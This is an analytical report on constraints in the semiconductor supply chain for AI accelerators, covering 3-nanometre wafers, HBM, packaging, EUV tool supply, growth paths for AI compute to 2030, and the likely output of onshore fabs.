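By the same estimates, the four companies used about 400,000 logic wafers (12% of the total) and about 540,000 CoWoS wafers (90%), or roughly 1.35 packaging wafers for each logic wafer. The ratio is above one because the silicon layer under the chips has to hold the memory as well as the processor. At that ratio, a fab making 20,000 wafers per month, the original plan for TSMC's first Arizona fab, would need about 27,000 CoWoS wafers per month if it made only accelerators. That is more than a third of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at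 the end of 2025.

Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory became the scarcest during 2025. Memory was short even though American export controls had by then cut off Chinese buyers of HBM, because demand from the four American designers grew fast enough to absorb nearly all the supply. The designers' total spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

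### How the shortage moved in 2026

In 2026 most of the leading accelerator families moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 all use it, as do the processors and network switches in their server racks. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, estimates that AI products would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. At that share, few phone chips would be left to displace, so AI chipmakers are losing a source of extra logic wafers that they had in 2025.

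TSMC couldn't respond quickly because it had no room for more machines. Chiam and colleagues point out that its capital spending passed its previous peak only in 2025, more than two years after the AI boom began. They expected that, for two years from March 2026, TSMC would have too little cleanroom space to meet demand. According to TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*, a planned 3-nanometre fab in Tainan (not the one TSMC announced in October) is due to open in the first half of 2027, before those in Arizona and Japan.

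Memory is also in short supply, but for a different reason. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel explained in a March 2026 podcast interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. He expected no meaningful new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028, which agrees with Epoch AI's expectation that the HBM shortage will last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV tools.

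HBM also takes about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary memory, and the ratio is approaching four with HBM4, the generation that Rubin uses. When ordinary memory became scarce too, its profit margins rose to about the level of HBM's or higher, so memory makers no longer had a financial reason to switch production to HBM.

Ordinary memory is far too slow to replace high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Patel, one HBM4 stack transfers about 2.5 terabytes per second, 20 to 40 times as much as ordinary memory connected along the same length of chip edge.

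Sources disagree about whether wafers or memory is now the tighter limit. Epoch AI's May 2026 account identifies memory as the tighter limit, while Chiam and colleagues rank 3-nanometre wafers first and memory second. They disagree partly because Epoch AI's data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the move to 3 nanometres.

At the end of 2026, the supply of 3-nanometre wafers is probably the main limit on output of the newest accelerators. TSMC's decision in October to add another 3-nanometre fab suggests that the shortage has not eased. HBM is almost as tight a limit, so extra wafers alone would soon stop helping. Memory is more likely to be the main limit for Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses the older N4 class of process. Blackwell still matters because Chiam and colleagues expected it to outsell Rubin in 2026.

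Packaging capacity remains tight, but it no longer seems to limit total AI chip output. TSMC plans its CoWoS packaging capacity around the number of 3-nanometre wafers it will have, since packaging lines would stand idle without dies. Customers can also use other packaging companies or Intel's rival technology, EMIB.

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes N4 wafers, so it can't relieve the 3-nanometre shortage, and any extra Blackwell dies it made would need HBM, which is already scarce. The second fab will make 3-nanometre wafers.

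### From an Arizona wafer to a finished accelerator

SemiMedia reported in April 2026 that chips made at TSMC's Phoenix fab for customers such as Apple and Nvidia still mostly went back to Taiwan for packaging. Wafers are light and extremely valuable, so flying them there adds little to the cost. While trade is open, the lack of packaging in Arizona hardly reduces the world's output of accelerators. But it would matter a great deal if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, because almost nobody near Phoenix could turn the fab's dies into accelerators.

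Two companies are building packaging plants in Arizona. Amkor, an American company that packages chips for other firms, broke ground in October 2025 on a $7 billion campus in Peoria, near Phoenix. Amkor plans to finish construction in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, according to Manufacturing Dive. It will work with TSMC to supply customers including Apple and Nvidia. Nvidia has already used Amkor to package some H200 accelerators, so the plant could realistically package accelerators too, although Apple's phone chips could take part of the capacity.

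TSMC began work on its own Phoenix packaging plant in 2026. TSMC executive Kevin Zhang said in April that the company aimed to have CoWoS and 3D stacking there before 2029, according to the Phoenix Business Journal. TSMC would build the plant on land it had planned to use for its sixth Arizona fab and could begin installing equipment at the end of 2027, according to a report summarized by TrendForce. That would fit a production start in 2028. TSMC didn't specify which packaging lines would open when in its December 2026 groundbreaking announcement, according to GeekRadar.

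It was unclear for a while whether the plant would package AI accelerators. An earlier report, also summarized by TrendForce, said it would focus on SoIC, which stacks dies directly on top of each other, and that CoWoS would stay in Taiwan. Zhang's statement is more reliable because it is more recent and comes from TSMC. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Fast-Tracks U.S. Packaging Plants for 2H26 Construction, 2028 Production* (2025) describes a second plant for CoPoS, a successor to CoWoS that uses large rectangular panels instead of round wafers. The 2028 production date looks optimistic, because TSMC expects large-scale CoPoS output in Taiwan only around the end of that year.

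The memory would still come mostly from Asia. SK Hynix and Samsung make their HBM mainly in South Korea, and Micron, the only American supplier, makes most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. So in 2028 a typical U.S.-made accelerator would probably have a processor made in Phoenix and memory made in South Korea, and be packaged in Phoenix or Peoria.

American memory plants come later. In December 2025 Micron was aiming to get the first wafers from a new fab in Boise, Idaho, in mid-2027 and to have a second Idaho fab operating by the end of 2028. It expected its New York site to supply chips from 2030. SK Hynix planned to start packaging HBM in West Lafayette, Indiana, in the second half of 2028.

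### How many AI chips the world's EUV tools could make

New buildings will gradually relieve the shortage of cleanroom space, but chipmakers then have to fill them with machines. Patel argues that EUV lithography machines will become the main limit by 2028 or 2029, because only ASML makes them. His estimate starts with the number of wafers needed to make enough Rubin chips for a one-gigawatt data center.

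1. The chips need about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers, 6,000 5-nanometre wafers and 170,000 memory wafers.
2. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
3. One tool processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that makes about 590,000 passes.
4. Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 tools, which Patel rounds to 3.5 tools for each gigawatt of chips produced per year.
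5. The world had 250–300 EUV tools at the start of 2026. Patel expected ASML to add 70 that year, 80 in 2027 and about 100 a year by 2030, for a total of around 700.
6. If all 700 tools served AI, they could support 200 gigawatts of new chips a year.

The 3.5 EUV tools cost about $1.2 billion, while the data center they supply with chips costs about $50 billion, so AI companies could easily afford to pay more for the tools. But ASML's suppliers can't expand quickly, particularly Zeiss, which makes the extremely precise mirrors.

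Memory accounts for about 780,000 of the 2 million EUV passes, or nearly 40%, even if each 5-nanometre wafer also needs 20 passes. A memory wafer needs only four or five passes, but a gigawatt of chips needs many memory wafers.

The wafer figure is roughly consistent with SemiAnalysis's other work. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the phone industry's 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, or about 109,000, could make 700,000 more Rubin processors. At that rate, 55,000 wafers make about 350,000 processors. A gigawatt would supply each with 2.9 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, which is plausible for Rubin. Both estimates come from the same firm, so this isn't an independent check.

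Patel's assumption about speed is more doubtful. He keeps throughput at 75 wafers an hour through 2030 and says he is ignoring improvements to keep the calculation simple. But ASML's tools are getting faster, and Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that the company also sells upgrades that let installed tools process more wafers. If the average reached 100 wafers an hour, a gigawatt would need only about 2.5 tools.

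ASML has also raised its plans since March. In July ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity at around 65 standard EUV tools, slightly below Patel's figure. It planned to add 30% for 2027, making about 85, and was studying another 30% for 2028, making about 110. According to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*, JPMorgan analysts came away from a meeting with ASML's finance chief with a similar figure for 2028. ASML could therefore pass 100 tools a year about two years earlier than Patel expected. This would raise the number of tools working in 2030 only modestly, because most of them will have shipped before the increase. Even if ASML made 110 a year from 2028 to 2030, the world would have about 755.

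The upper limit is lower still because customers need many months to install and test each machine, so machines delivered during 2030 would contribute little that year. Some machines will also be used to make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

| Assumption | Tools per gigawatt | Tools serving AI in 2030 | Gigawatts of chips a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 3.5 | 700 | 200 |
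| ASML makes 110 tools a year from 2028 | 3.5 | 755 | 215 |
| Average speed rises to 100 wafers an hour | 2.5 | 700 | 280 |
| Tools delivered during 2030 don't count | 3.5 | 600 | 170 |
| Half of all tools serve other products | 3.5 | 350 | 100 |

The estimate of 200 gigawatts shows the rough scale of the limit, but it isn't a hard maximum. It also measures electricity rather than computation. Later chips will do more work per watt than Rubin, so computing power could keep growing after gigawatts level off.

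Chipmakers could also reduce their need for EUV tools by returning to 7-nanometre-class processes, which can work without EUV, but Patel thinks they would lose too much performance for this to be attractive. Memory makers are working on 3D DRAM, which would yield far more memory from each EUV pass, but they expect it around the end of the decade or early in the next, too late to help much by 2030. Intel already uses ASML's newer high-NA tools, which print finer patterns, for some layers of its laptop chips, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). These tools add some capacity beyond ASML's figure of 65, which doesn't include them.

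Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026. If annual additions doubled every year, they would reach 160 gigawatts in 2029. The roughly 535 lithography tools that ASML's newer plan would put in the world's fabs by the start of that year could support about 150 gigawatts. The doubling is an assumption, but the supply of tools could become a limit around 2029 without extreme growth.

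The shortage of tools may come earlier than that. In October 2026 ASML said that its planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would fall short of demand, and that it was looking for ways to expand further, especially from 2028 (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). Customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML benefits when customers fear a shortage and order early, but companies rarely like to admit that they can't serve their customers. ASML didn't say how large the gap would be.

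This needn't contradict TSMC, which foresaw no bottlenecks in July, because a shortage would fall first on smaller or later buyers.

### Whether a subsidized fab adds capacity or moves it

If EUV tools are the limit, a subsidized fab may add nothing to the world's supply of AI chips. By Patel's figures, a 3-nanometre fab making 20,000 wafers per month needs about eight EUV tools. If ASML has sold everything it can make, those tools would otherwise have gone to another fab, quite possibly one of TSMC's in Taiwan.

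Total output could even fall a little. A tool that sits idle for a year could have done the EUV passes for about 0.3 gigawatts of chips, so output is lost if an overseas fab takes longer to start production, as TSMC's first Arizona fab did. A newcomer such as Rapidus could reduce output more, because while its yields are low, each of its tools would produce fewer working chips than the same tool would at TSMC.

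The opposite is true when buildings are scarcer than tools, as they have been in 2026. TSMC's second Arizona fab is the best example, because its shell was ready just as TSMC was running out of cleanroom space in Taiwan. TSMC would probably not have built an extra 3-nanometre shell so early without pressure and expected subsidies from the US government. Much of what the fab makes in its first year or two is therefore likely to add to total chip output, provided that memory makers can supply enough HBM.

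That argument is weaker for the later fabs. TSMC now knows demand is strong, and it had about $110 billion in cash and securities in mid-2026, so it doesn't need a subsidy to expand. It is building 13 leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan over the next several years. Government money is more likely to affect where TSMC builds than how much it builds. For Intel and Rapidus, which are short of money, a subsidy can determine whether a fab gets built, but their new fabs would still compete for the same tools.

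Existing fabs with spare capacity are an exception. If an AI company ordered accelerators from an Intel fab with idle tools, the order would add to the world's chip output even during a tool shortage. A government could encourage such orders by helping customers adapt their designs to Intel's process, which might add more AI chips than a grant for another fab building.

Subsidies for other scarce inputs can also raise AI chip output. While HBM is short, a new HBM plant increases accelerator production more than a new logic fab of the same size. The HBM plant would also need some EUV tools, but each wafer would go through far fewer EUV passes than a logic wafer does.

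Tool supply also responds to demand, given enough time. ASML is expanding because chipmakers keep raising their forecasts, and it began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026. If subsidized fabs place firm orders for 2029 and 2030 early enough, ASML and its suppliers may build more machines than they otherwise would. TSMC's fourth and fifth Arizona fabs, which could reach volume production in late 2029 and 2030, are late enough to benefit. The third fab needs its tools from September 2027, when ASML expects to be short of machines, so it is the most likely to take capacity from Taiwan.

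## How fast AI compute is growing and where it may stand in 2030

A fab that reaches full output in 2030 will supply a much bigger market than today's, though how much bigger depends on the measure. Published growth rates for AI compute range from less than twofold to fivefold a year, and most are right for the different things they measure.

- Compute sold per quarter is the computing power of the new AI chips that suppliers deliver in three months.
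- Total installed compute is the computing power of all the AI chips in data centers, old and new.
- The compute of the largest training run is the number of calculations one company spends on training one model, counted in FLOP (single additions or multiplications).
- Electrical power is what data centers need to run the chips, in gigawatts.

| Quantity | Recent level | Latest growth rate |
|---|---|---|
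| Compute sold per quarter | About 4 million H100-equivalents in late 2025 | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 |
| Total compute | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 |
| Largest training run | About 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known) | About 5-fold a year since 2020 |
| Electrical power | About 30 gigawatts for all chips sold by the end of 2025 | About 1.8-fold a year for newly sold chips |

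### Compute sold and compute installed

Compute sold per quarter matters most for a chip factory, because it is the output of the whole supply chain. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, as companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the success of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown may only reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recognized no Rubin sales by the quarter that ended in July.

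Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* infers Nvidia's sales from its revenue, first dividing each quarter's revenue among chip types using the company's comments to investors. It then converts sales of each type into H100-equivalents by comparing the chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's. For example, Google's TPU v7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Most estimates for individual chip types have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of two. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

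An earlier, widely quoted figure from Epoch AI is that total AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This growth rate is higher than that of recent sales partly because it includes the surge of 2023. After a surge, the total keeps growing faster than sales for a while. Suppose sales in four successive years are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 units, so that they grow sixfold and then 2.5-fold twice. The running total is then 1, 7, 22 and 59.5 units, and it grows 3.1-fold and 2.7-fold in the last two years. The real total has followed the same pattern, tripling in 2025 and growing 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The 3.3-fold figure is probably also a little too high, because the dataset starts in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, which makes the early totals too small.

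Chips take time to install, so fewer are running than have been sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were operating by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

H100-equivalents also leave out memory and the links between chips, which affect how useful a chip is. Epoch AI built an index that includes them, and found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. For a company that mainly runs agents, supply has therefore grown faster than the standard measure indicates.

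### Training runs and power

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, about 160,000 H100s would take three months to do that much computation. There is little evidence for the trend after early 2025, because the leading companies disclose less about their newest models.

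Training runs can grow faster than the chip supply only while the companies behind them take a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, they will have over 80% after five years. If the total grows only 2.6-fold a year, their share would reach 100% in under four years. After that, the largest developers' compute can't grow much faster than the chip supply, and the output of new fabs will limit them more directly.

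The power that new AI chips need grows more slowly than the compute they provide. Epoch AI finds that leading chips do about 40% more work per watt each year, so 2.5-fold annual growth in compute sold implies roughly 1.8-fold growth in power. Spending trends suggest a similar rate, since the largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year and the number of watts per dollar spent on AI chips has stayed roughly flat.

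Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold through 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand. It multiplies each chip's maximum rated power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The result is probably too high, since chips don't all run at maximum power at once, and Epoch AI's sales documentation gives a multiplier closer to two, which would bring the total to about 24 gigawatts.

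Applying the same method to Epoch AI's chip-by-chip table gives roughly 13 gigawatts for chips sold through 2024. Chips sold in 2025 therefore added about 17 gigawatts. At 1.8-fold growth, chips sold in 2026 would add about 30 gigawatts, which fits reasonably well with Patel's estimate of 20 gigawatts for the United States alone.

### More wafers or more compute per wafer

Compute sold can grow because fabs process more wafers or because each wafer yields more computing power. Only the growth in wafers needs new fabs, so how much new fabs matter depends largely on how much of the total growth comes from more wafers.

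Over the long run, performance per chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the 2.5-fold annual growth in total compute by 1.6 gives growth of about 1.6-fold a year in the number of chips. Performance per chip jumps when a new generation arrives, but between jumps, growth in compute can come almost entirely from making more chips. Epoch AI's table shows that Nvidia and Google together sold about 660,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2023 and 1.62 million a year later. The number of chips grew 2.5-fold and their combined compute 2.6-fold. Better performance per chip contributed a larger share of the growth in Google's TPU compute. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, shipped 65% more chips, each with about 20% more compute on average, so total compute doubled.

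Compute per chip also overstates the improvement, because chips have been getting bigger. The H100 has about three times the compute of its predecessor, the A100, on a die of almost the same size, partly because it moved from a 7-nanometre-class process to a 5-nanometre-class one. Nvidia's next flagship, the B200, has a little over twice the compute of an H100, but it joins two dies of about that size and uses the same class of process, so compute per unit of silicon hardly rose. Over both steps, from 2020 to 2024, compute per wafer grew perhaps 1.4-fold a year. Rubin's move to 3 nanometres should bring a larger jump.

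In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI accelerators would grow by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties each year from 2024 to 2029. If its prices don't fall, the number of wafers it sells for these chips would grow no more than about 1.6-fold a year.

A reasonable assumption is therefore that the number of wafers and the compute per wafer each grow 1.6-fold, which multiplies to about 2.5-fold growth in total compute. If compute per wafer grows only 1.4-fold, the number of wafers has to grow 1.8-fold to reach the same total.

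At these rates, compute sold per year would grow 39-fold from 2026 to 2030, while the number of wafers would grow less than sevenfold. The four largest American designers used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers in 2025. If that number grew 1.6-fold a year, they would need about 4.2 million in 2030, more than the whole industry's output of 3-nanometre and 5-nanometre-class wafers in 2025. Taking wafers from phones and PCs can't meet that demand, so the trend can't continue to 2030 without many new fabs somewhere.

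TSMC expects its yearly 2-nanometre output to double in 2027 (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). TSMC used to stop adding capacity to a process once the process reached a target, but it has dropped that practice and is still building 3-nanometre fabs (EconoTimes, 2026, *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins*).

### What forecasters have projected

The best-known early projection is *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI published in 2024. They asked whether power, chip manufacturing, training data or delays inside the hardware would stop the compute used in training runs from growing about fourfold a year. They concluded that power and chips were the tightest limits, but that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected the largest single data center campuses to reach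 1–5 gigawatts by then.

The industry has mostly kept pace with that projection. To reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow only about threefold a year from Grok 4, released in mid-2025, which is well below the recent rate. Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, already has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, according to Epoch AI, so it has reached the bottom of the projected range for campuses years early. Epoch AI also finds that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown more than threefold a year.

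*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that if the trends from 2019 to 2025 continue, with power and cost doubling every year, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 would use 2 million chips, cost $200 billion in hardware and need 9 gigawatts of power. This is more a calculation of what the trend requires than a prediction that someone will build such a machine.

TSMC's forecast deserves more weight than most because TSMC makes nearly all the chips in question and its building plans help make the forecast come true, though this also means the forecast is partly a plan. Its January guidance looks out of date. TSMC expected total revenue to grow by about 25% a year from 2024 to 2029, but revenue grew 36% in 2025, and in October the company forecast 44% for 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). If TSMC meets that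 forecast, growth could slow to 16% a year from 2027 to 2029 and revenue would still hit the January target. Wei said the same month that growth in AI accelerators, a measure that excludes server CPUs, would probably be higher than the guidance, EconoTimes reports.

TSMC's capital spending shows how much output it is preparing for. It spent $101 billion in the three years to 2025, including $40.9 billion in 2025 itself. In July 2026 TSMC raised its budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and said it would spend far more in the next three years than in the past three. It hasn't given a number for 2027, but 张 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. Those forecasts imply that spending will grow 35–48% a year from 2025 to 2027. Spending growth doesn't translate directly into wafer growth,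 because each new node costs more per wafer of capacity and much of the money buys output that arrives two or three years later.

AI companies' own targets are higher. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its computing power roughly quadrupled in each of those two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12, its capacity would grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025. Anthropic's expanded deal with Amazon is meant to bring 1 gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips online during 2026. Outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have 5–6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026.

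Companies may not reach such targets, and TSMC discounts them. Wei told analysts in July that he believed every customer was telling the truth, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". Several companies may each be planning to win the same market, which they cannot all do.

### Three paths to 2030

The paths below start from the estimate of 30 gigawatts added in 2026. Gigawatts here measure the power that newly sold AI chips would need at full load, including cooling and other overheads. The last column assumes that chip efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year; the equivalent figure for 2026 is about 33 million.

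| Path | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | H100-equivalents sold in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 GW | 36 GW | 36 GW | 36 GW | About 150 million |
| Middle | 42 GW | 59 GW | 82 GW | 115 GW | About 490 million |
| High | 54 GW | 97 GW | 150 GW | 200 GW | About 850 million |

In the low path, additions grow by 20% in 2027, in line with the survey's average forecast for TSMC's capital spending that year, and then stay flat as AI spending levels off. Companies have already ordered much of what they will install in 2027, so a sudden halt before then seems unlikely.

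On the middle path, additions grow by 40% a year. That is much slower than the recent 70% growth in cloud companies' spending and close to the growth analysts expect in TSMC's investment. Compute sold would roughly double each year instead of growing 2.5-fold.

The high path continues the present 1.8-fold growth through 2028. The supply of EUV tools then limits it to about 150 gigawatts in 2029 and about 200 in 2030, even if every tool is used to make AI chips.

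TSMC's January guidance for AI accelerator revenue implies growth between the middle and high paths. If the gigawatts of AI compute added each year grew as fast as that revenue, about 180 gigawatts would be added in 2030. The middle path is lower because adding 180 gigawatts would leave too few EUV tools to make chips for phones and ordinary computers.

Compute sold per year grows more than fourfold by 2030 even on the low path, because chips keep improving. The three paths differ much more in how many fabs they need.

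### Power, money and chip supply

On the low path, the world would add more than New York State's peak power demand every year, and on the middle path it would add nearly four times that peak in 2030 alone. Sevilla and colleagues had good reason to put power near the top of their list. But a power shortage should leave chips waiting in storage, and there was little sign of that in 2025. During the year, CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, cut the time between delivery and use from about three months to weeks. TSMC now checks how far along its customers' data centers are, down to the buildings and racks, so that its chips don't end up in inventory. If power does run short, TSMC will probably slow its expansion, which would delay fabs that are still under construction.

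Money looks like the harder limit over several years. According to Epoch AI, total AI capital spending was on course to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* found in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies would then have to borrow or sell shares, and lenders can cut back in much less time than it takes to open a fab.

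Since watts per dollar have stayed roughly flat, spending has to grow about as fast as gigawatts do. The middle path would then cost nearly $4 trillion in 2030 and the high path nearly $7 trillion. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, the middle path would cost almost $6 trillion.

Revenue might pay for this. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But Epoch AI argues that once the leading developers use most of the world's compute, keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year. It considers that feasible only if AI is by then dramatically speeding up economic growth. The high path is less demanding, but it probably still requires AI revenue of trillions of dollars a year by the end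 of the decade.

Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly if spending levels off. The stock of chips would keep growing for years, each new generation would still improve on the last, and companies could go on training new models with the compute they already had.

Chip supply is currently the limit on AI compute growth. In July Wei called the gap between demand and supply very large and said packaging was so tight that it limited customers' growth. 郑 reports that by October he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests as TSMC expanded. Wei has also said that demand might dip before the end of the decade. A dip in 2028 would come as several of the new fabs were starting production.

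## How much of the world's AI compute onshore plants could supply

In 2030, chip plants in the United States, Europe and Japan could supply roughly a tenth of the world's new AI chips, measured by the electrical power the chips need. The share would be only about 2% if phone chips and server CPUs took most of the wafers and the unfinished plants opened a year late. It would be about 20% if the plants opened on time and mostly made AI processors.

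The calculation for each plant is

gigawatts of AI chips per year = N × a / w

where N is the number of wafers the plant makes in a year, a is the fraction that becomes AI chips, and w is the number of wafers in a gigawatt's worth of chips. It assumes that memory makers and packaging plants can turn all the processor dies into finished chips. It also ignores the few months this takes, which slightly flatters a plant that is still ramping up.

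### Wafers per month at each plant

Chipmakers rarely publish the capacity of individual fabs. TSMC says on its website that the whole Arizona campus will make "tens of thousands" of wafers per month, a range so broad that it is consistent with almost any forecast.

The best capacity figures are for TSMC's first two Arizona fabs. TSMC originally planned 20,000 wafers per month for the first. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the fab's capacity was due to grow 1.8-fold during 2026, so if it ends the year at 20,000, it began at about 11,000. In 2022 TSMC expected about 50,000 wafers per month from the two fabs together, which leaves about 30,000 for the second.

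The best guide to the capacity of the third, fourth and fifth fabs is the output of similar buildings in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware cites reports that TSMC reached about 60,000 wafers per month of 3-nanometre chips at the end of 2023, using two or three buildings. That is 20,000–30,000 per building, and 25,000 is a reasonable middle figure.

Intel's Fab 52 should reach about 40,000, also according to Tom's Hardware. Rapidus plans 25,000, and Japan has so far approved a subsidy for 6,000 at TSMC's second Kumamoto fab. The 20,000 used below for Samsung's Taylor plant is a guess.

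The table gives each year's average monthly wafer output, in thousands. Start dates are current targets or estimates, rounded to the nearest quarter, except for Rapidus, which starts a year behind its plan. Output rises in a straight line to full capacity over 18 months. Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Plant | Start of volume production | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
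|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, fab 1 | Already producing | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 2 | October 2027 | 1 | 15 | 29 | 30 | 30 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 3 | January 2029 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 23 | 25 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 4 | October 2029 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 13 | 24 |
| TSMC Arizona, fab 5 | April 2030 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, fab 2 | January 2029 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
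| Intel Arizona, Fab 52 | Already producing | 39 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Samsung, Taylor | July 2027 | 2 | 13 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Rapidus, first fab | January 2029 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 23 | 25 |
| Total | | 61 | 88 | 129 | 179 | 211 |

Intel's fab, which makes CPUs, accounts for almost two thirds of the 2027 total. The table leaves out the first Kumamoto fab and the Dresden fab, whose processes are too old, and Intel's Irish fab, which makes CPUs and has no published capacity. It also leaves out Intel's Ohio site, Terafab and TSMC's possible Texas campus, which are unlikely to produce much before the end of 2031.

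### The second Arizona fab, step by step

TSMC's second Arizona fab is the most useful plant to work through, because it will make 3-nanometre chips and has a firm target date.

1. If the fab opens at the start of October 2027, it will be a sixth of the way through its ramp at the end of that year and five sixths of the way through at the end of 2028. Its average output in 2028 is therefore half of 30,000, or 15,000 wafers per month.
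2. That makes 180,000 wafers in 2028. The fab reaches full capacity in April 2029, makes about 350,000 wafers that year and 360,000 in 2030.
3. Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 3-nanometre wafers. If every wafer went to AI, the fab could supply 3.3 gigawatts in 2028 and 6.5 gigawatts in 2030.
4. On the middle path for AI growth, the world adds 59 gigawatts in 2028, 82 in 2029 and 115 in 2030. The fab's share would be about 5.6% in 2028, peak at 7.8% in 2029 and fall back to 5.7% in 2030.
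5. If phones and CPUs take half the wafers, those shares halve. If they take four fifths, the fab supplies 1.3 gigawatts in 2030, or about 1% of the world's additions.

By the same arithmetic, a fab making 20,000 wafers per month makes 240,000 a year, or at most 4.4 gigawatts of AI chips.

Patel's figure is for 3-nanometre (N3) wafers, but the later Arizona fabs will use 2-nanometre (N2) processes. TSMC said in its *Q2 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) that N2 packs at least 15% more onto each chip than an improved version of N3. Designers can use N2 to run chips 10–15% faster at the same power or to cut power by 25–30% at the same speed. A gigawatt needs about 48,000 wafers if they choose speed, because each wafer's chips draw more power in total, and about 66,000 if they choose lower power. So 55,000 is a fair figure for N2 too, although each gigawatt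 will do more computing.

Data for 2025 suggest a much lower number, about 24,000 wafers per gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the four largest American designers used about 400,000 advanced logic wafers that year, and that the chips sold needed about 17 gigawatts. The difference is probably partly because Patel's number covers the whole Rubin family, including CPUs and network chips that now also use 3-nanometre wafers, while Epoch AI counted accelerators. Epoch AI's power estimate is also on the high side, which lowers the ratio. The lower figure would more than double the gigawatts from each wafer made in Arizona, but also from each wafer made in Taiwan, so it changes the onshore share less than it seems to.

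### Phones, CPUs and AI processors

The fraction of wafers that goes to AI is harder to estimate than the number of wafers. TSMC doesn't publish it for any one fab.

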